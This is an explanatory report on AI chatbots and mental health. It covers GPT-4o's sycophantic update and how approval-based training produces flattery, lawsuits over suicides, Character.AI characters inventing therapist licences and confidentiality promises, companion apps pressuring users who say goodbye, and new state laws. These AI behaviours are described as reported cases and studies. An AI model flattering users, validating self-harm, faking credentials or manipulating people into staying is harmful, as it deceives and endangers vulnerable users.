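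By Sunday 27 April, after monitoring use of the new version for two days, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

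OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Three days later, the longer post disclosed the testers' doubts and the decision to release anyway. OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission, so it is probably true. But the about 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week could learn of the warning only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

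OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers first train a model like GPT-4o to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, and then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. They repeat this a huge number of times.

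The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose a woman writes that she is never speaking to her sister again after a quarrel and asks whether she is right. One answer agrees with her. Another sympathises but asks how her sister might describe the quarrel. Users might rate the agreeable answer 9 out of 10 and the frank one 5, while on the other signals the agreeable answer scores 3 and the frank one 8. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 4.2. If they make up three-fifths, the agreeable answer does, by 6.6 to 6.2.

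These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said what weights it used. But it described the same kind of shift, in which the update's combined changes weakened the influence of the primary signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

A model can become flattering without anyone intending it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that models can learn to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving their answers. One such quirk is that people rate an answer straight after reading it. The woman will know only months later whether breaking with her sister was a mistake, and by then she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. The training also shapes general habits, so a model that has learned to agree about quarrels and business ideas may also agree with a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him.

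### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update could not have contributed to his death, whatever role ChatGPT played. OpenAI presumably went back to a version he had used. Withdrawing the update reversed a sudden change for the worse, but it could not show that the older GPT-4o was safe for someone in his position.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC, later gave more detail in its *First Amended Complaint*. Their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his anxiety and numbness by late autumn. By March, the lawyers say, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the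 version of you you let him see". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one.

OpenAI uses an automated classifier to score messages and images for the probability that they involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also says ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

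The lawyers say very little followed. Fortune (2025) reported when the family sued that ChatGPT sometimes suggested crisis resources but often did not. ChatGPT never ended a conversation, although OpenAI's software routinely blocks requests for copyrighted text. The lawyers argue that the company could have used similar technology to stop these conversations or send them to a person for review.

Fewer than half of the 377 flagged messages, 181, scored above 50 per cent, and only 23 scored above 90 per cent. In his last conversation, Adam sent an image that plainly showed his intention, and it scored zero. Software generated the flags, so they do not by themselves show that any employee knew about him. But a person reading a few weeks of these messages together would hardly have needed a score to see that he was at risk. The classifier's errors are a reason to look at whole conversations,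 which the complaint says OpenAI was able to do.

Part of the case concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before release. The lawyers infer from a document published with its successor, GPT-5, that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. It scored 100 per cent on one measure of self-harm safety, but only 73.5 per cent when OpenAI tested it again with conversations of several turns. The lawyers accuse the company of concealing the danger, which they would have to prove. But OpenAI itself wrote, on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". People tend to have long conversations with a confidant, so the original tests were poorly suited to that use.

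The family also blames changes to the Model Spec. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, after which Adam's use rose steeply. The timing doesn't prove much, because a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. A rule to keep talking also has a humane purpose, since a flat refusal may make a suicidal person feel turned away. The rule becomes dangerous if the model also agrees to requests it should refuse.

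### OpenAI's defence

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' suit by denying that it had caused Adam's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, ChatGPT could still have given him dangerous answers in between, so a court would need to read the conversations in full.

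Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, which the company said followed safety rules more consistently. It planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to name trusted contacts. These changes do not decide the lawsuit, because companies often improve a product after an accident without admitting that the old one was defective.

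In other cases OpenAI has denied any legal responsibility. One plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That defence may be harder to use over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims filed seven suits that April, alleging that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If so, the company had at least some warning. The court would still have to decide whether the warning was specific enough to act on, and whether a chatbot company has any legal duty to people who have never used its product.

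### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of psychosis, suicide risk or emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society calculated the counts for psychosis and suicide, and the count for emotional attachment is calculated the same way.

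| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the descriptions, and used them to measure how common such conversations were in real traffic. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them together would count some people more than once. The numbers also don't show how ChatGPT affected these people. Many must have been suicidal or psychotic before they used it, and some may have got help from it.

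Rare conditions are hard to count with software. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, would find 99 of the 100 sick people but also flag about 10,000 healthy ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms, but it did not publish its detector's error rates. Its estimates could therefore be too high, or too low if many people in crisis never say anything explicit. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

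In the same post, OpenAI reported that 92 per cent of an updated GPT-5's answers in difficult test conversations about psychosis and similar problems met its standard, according to an automated grader, compared with 27 per cent for the version released in August. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 27 per cent does not mean that GPT-5 had been failing most distressed users. Still, in August the company had presented GPT-5 as a significant advance in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance.

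Clinicians saw a smaller gain. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two results compare the updated model with different older ones, so they do not contradict each other. But the clinicians' figure is the safer guide, because OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the automated grader. Even the clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

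### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users complained, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing the model each day.

ChatGPT has so many users that even that share could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some protested and campaigned to keep the model, and some mourned it as a companion or partner. Their attachment is poor evidence of whether GPT-4o helped or harmed them. A model trained to please would attract loyal users even if it didn't help them, and a lonely person may have valued the company. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from careful and vulnerable users on the same day.

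### The other lawsuits

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". OpenAI's account of the April update supports a small part of this claim, since the company acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But it does not show that anyone called the model dangerous before its release in May 2024.

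Several cases involve delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. That December, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Adams was harmed by someone else's conversations, so she could not have stopped using the product or complained about it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit in which a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

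One of the newer cases suggests the problem may not have ended with GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after the model left ChatGPT and half a year after OpenAI reported its improvements. His father says that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. These claims are also untested, but if they are accurate, Mathias was not protected by the improvement in average scores.

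A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of the cases in early 2026 over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objection, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage the evidence and legal questions that the cases share. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let a related federal case over the Connecticut killing continue, although OpenAI argued that it duplicated the state case. He ruled only on whether the two cases could run side by side, not on who was at fault, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

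The main legal dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, so those rules do not apply. The families answer that choices such as building in emotional intimacy are design defects. Courts have disagreed about how to treat social media. The National Law Review contrasts a California ruling that Facebook is more like a service with a federal ruling that examined each feature separately. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

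At least one lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", the legal idea that someone who takes on a protective task must do it with reasonable care. This claim could make a company liable for scanning conversations for danger and then ignoring the results. It could also encourage a cautious company to scan less.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, on different grounds. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI quickly withdrew the April update, which is evidence against such intent in the update itself, but not in the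 design choices the company kept. California's attorney general sued in November, also over safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Who held the evidence

OpenAI usually had evidence of problems before anyone else. Its testers had doubts about the April update before release, and its staff recognised the problem within two days of the full rollout. If the Raines' figures are right, its software was flagging Adam's messages four months before he died. His parents found the conversations only after his death, when they searched his devices. The Habibs waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined their son's devices.

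Unlike most therapy clients, the users always had transcripts of their conversations. But a teenager hiding his plans does not want to show anyone the transcripts, and a man who believes his delusions sees nothing in his transcripts to report.

OpenAI also had the most power to act. It could have interrupted a single conversation, and in April 2025 it replaced a model for everyone in about a day. Parents and doctors could do neither. In August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Trusted contacts would let someone else act, but only if the user chooses to name one.

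Some users object to the existing monitoring. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two users filed in September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI lets outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI should have been able to send Adam's conversations to a human reviewer. To find users like him, reviewers would also have to read the private conversations of many people who were in no danger.

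## Character.AI and Replika: attachment, false credentials and sudden change

Character.AI and Replika are companion apps. Some Character.AI characters claimed to be licensed therapists. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, and many users reacted as if someone had died.

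### How a companion app works

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so before each reply a companion app gives it a description of the character, some stored information about the user and the latest messages. The model then writes a plausible reply for that character. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), people talk with Character.AI's characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange.

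Users can create Character.AI characters by filling in a short form with a name, tagline, description and greeting. The company's model supplies the rest. The allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) describe characters that stutter, write "Uhm" and appear to be typing. Many insist they are real people when asked. Some companion apps also send notifications in the character's voice to bring users back.

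Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. An app that shows advertisements earns more the longer people use it. A subscription app, such as Character.AI's premium version at $9.99 a month, earns nothing extra from longer chats and has to pay for the computing, but it depends on users renewing. Therapists who charge by the session also have a reason to keep clients coming back, and some patients stayed at the Center for Feeling Therapy for nine years. Unlike a therapist, who can only see so many people in a week, a companion app can always take on more users.

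### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye such as "I'm heading off now", which is the app's last chance to keep the user from leaving. (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.) GPT-4o played the user. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye.

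Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pleading or a hint that the user would miss something. They found it in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.AI and 13.5 per cent from Chai. The average for these five was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced none.

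Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. But it differs from the other apps in several ways, so its result does not prove that the need for income causes the manipulation. The study also can't show that any company wrote these replies on purpose. A character described as a jealous girlfriend may plead with the user to stay because the model is following that description. Whether or not a company intended the replies, it could have found them by running the same test.

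To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

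| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

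The effect was small, an extra minute or so with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the participants were being paid. Most conversations also end without a goodbye, although goodbyes are more common in long ones. But curiosity and anger explained the extra time and messages better than enjoyment did, and many participants kept answering out of politeness.

The most effective reply, a hint of "one more thing", was also one of the least resented. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to quit or to warn others. Pressure from customers may therefore end the crudest tactics but leave this one in place. Oversight that relies on complaints would probably miss it too.

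### Characters that claimed a licence

The American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate chatbots posing as therapists. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer groups sent a longer complaint to the commission and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) describes the groups' tests of characters on Character.AI and a similar Meta service.

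Character.AI's most popular therapy character had more than 46 million interactions and the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). It told the testers that it had practised since 1999 and held a counselling licence. When they asked for the licence number, it said its code of ethics did not allow it to give one. It also promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's terms allowed the company to use what people typed.

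The testers then made a trauma therapist character and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed to have a North Carolina licence and gave a made-up number. So a company can't solve the problem just by stopping users from writing false credentials. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned that therapists have licences, and it invents one when the role seems to require it.

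The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the labels matter less than this suggests. His blog's post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says that characters called "Therapist" sound "more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services". That is fair for many users, and we can't tell from the 46 million interactions how many people were fooled. But someone who asks for a licence number is no longer playing and is checking whether the therapist is real. The consumer groups asked for one and got a false answer.

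Pennsylvania, acting through its State Board of Medicine, sued Character.AI's owner for unlicensed practice on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A state investigator had opened an account and talked to "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry. The state says Emilie claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a fake licence number. When asked whether it could assess the investigator for antidepressants, it answered, "Well technically, I could", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

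Anyone can test a chatbot that is open to the public, and the test leaves a transcript, so the investigator did not need an injured patient to come forward. In Utah, by contrast, the licensing division had asked a young man to go back to the therapist he said had groped him and secretly record a session. Since the chatbot investigation, some states have passed laws against chatbots that imply they have credentials.

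### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release their model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, so they left and started their own company. If that is right, Google's internal check constrained the two men only while they worked there. In August 2024 Google hired them back as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology.

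Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's son, began using the app in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but he also used a chatbot presented as a "licensed CBT therapist". One character, Daenerys Targaryen, told him it loved him and asked him not to take an interest in other women. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without the character.

Sewell's parents saw him withdraw and took him to a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In New York, patients' later therapists had helped to bring down the psychiatrist Arnold Mandelstam, but only because the patients told them about him. In February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone because of his behaviour. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to it right now. The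 character urged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the characters' words were protected speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what caused Sewell's death.

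The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the company free to argue the point again. The Consumer Federation of America soon described the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover a chatbot's output. The judge doubted whether words that a model generates express any person's choice to say something. Goldman called this doubt plainly wrong, since speech consists of stringing words together.

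On the second question, she held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than about ideas expressed in it. Goldman replied that this distinction fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is reasonable for the characters' human mannerisms, which are a design choice but exist mostly in the text they produce. It is weaker for the missing age check, which a court can examine without reading the conversations.

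The judge also found that the company owed users like Sewell a duty of care, because by releasing the app to the public it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. This rule is broader than the duty to prevent suicide that Florida law can impose on someone who takes a person into custody, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the custody rule did not apply. Under the broader rule, a company can owe users a duty of care even if it is not their therapist.

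A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants before a jury heard the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The settlements spared the families a trial, but the public did not get findings like those from California's long hearing on the Center for Feeling Therapy.

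### Teenagers shut out, and a bankruptcy

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024. A year later it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. It announced the ban about four weeks ahead and in the meantime limited teenagers' chats to two hours a day, lowering the limit in steps. This gave them some time to adjust. A teenager who lies about their age might still get past the ban.

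Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits must have hurt the company, but Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also pointed to poor revenue. The company did not lack users, as Pennsylvania had put the app's monthly total at more than 20 million.

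Its users' conversations then became one of the assets it could sell. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories objected, saying that the data came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The number of minors' accounts doesn't prove that the ban on teenagers failed, because a teenager can still have an account after losing the right to chat.

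*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes an earlier filing in which attorneys general quoted a Character.AI "therapist" that consumer groups had tested. The character had said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," but it had no power to keep that promise.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company backed by a New York investment firm, won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI said that the buyer would keep the app running and that adults' chat histories would transfer with it, so that users could continue without interruption. Minors' accounts and data would not be transferred. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

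The transfer is probably better for an attached adult than losing the character, but it also gives their secrets to a new owner they did not choose.

### Replika's change in February 2023

Replika gives each user a single companion. Its maker, Luka, used to offer erotic role-play to paying users. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator had read press reports and tested the app itself. It found that the app had no functioning age check and gave replies unsuitable for children, and it warned of the risk to emotionally fragile people.

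Within days, companions around the world began rejecting their users' sexual advances and changing the subject, even when they had been affectionate for months or years. The Garante had not asked for this, since its order covered only Italy. Luka may have been reacting to the order or acting on existing plans. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used Reddit posts and experiments to study the reaction. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. In a separate survey, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

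People who post on a forum after an unwelcome change are likely to be the most upset users, and some were angry at losing a feature they had paid for. But that anger does not explain why the users who mourned most were the ones who felt their companion had lost its identity. Users reacted similarly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

Such a loss is hard to avoid because the companion exists only as the company's software, and a new filter can change it for everyone overnight. Some members of the Sullivan Institute could follow their therapists to New Rochelle when the group broke up, but Replika's users couldn't go elsewhere to find the old companion.

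In March 2023 Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newer users. The people most attached to the app, whom a safety measure might have been meant to protect, therefore went back to the old version.

Even if the measure was right, its timing could have been harmful. Therapists are expected to prepare clients for the end of treatment and suggest someone else who can help if needed. Luka could have given users notice, explained what would change and told them where to find help. But if a character is encouraging a child to hurt himself, the company should stop it at once and deal with the distress afterwards.

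In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and for its lack of age checks. The fine took more than two years, but the original order had applied immediately. Data protection law allowed the regulator to act without first finding a user who would complain or deciding whether Replika was therapy.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

The Replika users who grieved had presumably been getting something they valued. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues report an experiment in which people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to an AI companion as after talking to another person, and more than after watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. When people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, loneliness again fell after the conversations.

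These are good experiments on a short-term effect. They measured how people felt just before and just after a chat, and most participants were not already attached to a companion. They can't show whether someone who talks to a companion every night for a year ends up with more or fewer friends.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had chosen to use Replika, most of whom were lonely. Thirty said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, and people whom the app had harmed may have stopped using it before the survey. Even so, it would be wrong to dismiss these 30 reports while taking the lawsuits seriously, because both rest on individual cases in which it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

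The longest of the experiments points to a possible harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, so lonely people may simply have talked more. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, without a companion's fixed character, and four weeks is short compared with the ten months Sewell Setzer spent on Character.AI.

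## Laws that apply therapy rules to chatbots

Six American state laws that took effect between May 2025 and January 2026 apply some of the oversight that therapists face to chatbots. Illinois lets only licensed professionals provide therapy, and Nevada bars companies from offering AI built or advertised as a therapist. One California law bars AI from implying that it has a health licence. Utah limits how companies can use what people tell chatbots. New York and a second California law require companion chatbots to respond when a user mentions suicide.

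The laws cover different products, as an ordinary case shows. Suppose a woman talks to a general-purpose AI assistant every night about whether to leave her husband. The assistant remembers their earlier conversations, sympathises and gives advice, but never calls itself a therapist. The woman is an adult and has no thoughts of suicide.

### Who may offer therapy: Illinois and Nevada

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bans anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The woman's mental health might well improve when she talks about her marriage, so a strict regulator could argue that her assistant provides therapy.

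The assistant is probably outside the act, although the wording does not settle the matter. Its maker can reasonably argue that the definition depends on what a service is for, and that the company provides a tool for all sorts of tasks. It can also point to the exemption for self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", although a chatbot that answers her questions is not much like a self-help book.

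The act is clearer about licensed therapists. They can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they can't let it make treatment decisions, "detect emotions or mental states" or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. If the woman's therapist set up a chatbot to comfort her between sessions, the therapist would break the law. She can get the same comfort from a general assistant, although only the therapist's chatbot would have a qualified person responsible for it.

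The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) sets a narrower test. It bars companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Such care includes marriage and family therapy, so the law covers the woman's subject, but her assistant is outside the ban because its maker did not build it specifically for that. OpenAI worked with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT answers people in crisis. Under Nevada's test, a cautious company might worry that such work brings its assistant closer to being "specifically programmed" for care.

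Nevada also prohibits a company from saying or implying that its AI can provide professional care, or from having the AI say so if the company "knowingly cause[s] or program[s]" it to. The word "knowingly" could matter a great deal, because Character.AI's characters falsely claimed to be licensed without being told to. A company could say it never intended its AI to make such claims, though this would be less convincing after someone had published the transcripts.

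### Claiming a licence: California's AB 489

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies existing bans on false health credentials to anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses the forbidden terms in its "advertising or functionality". "Functionality" seems to include what a chatbot says in conversation. The bill does not contain the word "knowingly", and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The state's health licensing boards enforce the law.

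One of them is the California Board of Psychology, which issued a *Legislative Advisory AB 489 (Bonta)* on the new rules. In Steve Bearman's case, the same board was satisfied once he removed words such as "therapist" from his profiles. AB 489 similarly doesn't restrict what the woman's assistant tells her about her husband, as long as it doesn't claim to be a qualified marriage counsellor. If it did, a board could go to court to stop it.

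In April 2026, less than four months after the law took effect, a state senate committee's analysis, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), noted continuing concern about chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

### Confidentiality and advertising: Utah

Utah allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which House Bill 452 added to the state code, adapts a therapist's duties to protect confidentiality and avoid conflicts of interest. A company may not sell a user's messages or share them with third parties, with some exceptions for health information, such as passing it to contractors who help run the chatbot. The company also may not use those messages to choose which products to advertise to the user. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user first uses it, whenever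 they return after a week away, and whenever they ask.

These rules apply only to a "mental health chatbot". To count as one, a chatbot must have conversations that resemble the confidential ones people have with therapists, as the woman's do. It must also be one that the company presents as able to provide therapy or help people manage mental health conditions, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so.

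An unhappy marriage is not a mental health condition, but the second part of the test concerns what people believe the chatbot can do, whatever this user wants from it. Many people already use generative AI for help with their mental health, and a court might find it reasonable to believe that a chatbot can provide that help. Utah's law could therefore cover a general assistant whose maker never mentions mental health.

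The ban on sharing messages might also matter when a company fails and its users' chats go up for sale, as Character.AI's did.

Utah also gives companies a legal defence if they file a safety policy with the state, according to *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by a wellness app company. This encourages companies to plan for problems before anyone complains, but a written policy does not show how the chatbot behaves.

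### Crisis protocols and reminders: California and New York

The mental health professions expect a therapist to act when a client is in danger of suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives companies that run companion chatbots a limited version of that duty. They must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will post the reports online. Outsiders now get such figures mainly when a company volunteers them. But a count of referrals won't show how many people in crisis the chatbot failed to refer.

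SB 243 probably covers the woman's assistant. It defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but people use general assistants for far more. The technology site Built In reads the law as covering ChatGPT. Before the bill passed, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. chatbot bill may make AI assistants into liabilities* warned that it might even cover a bank's financial wellness bot.

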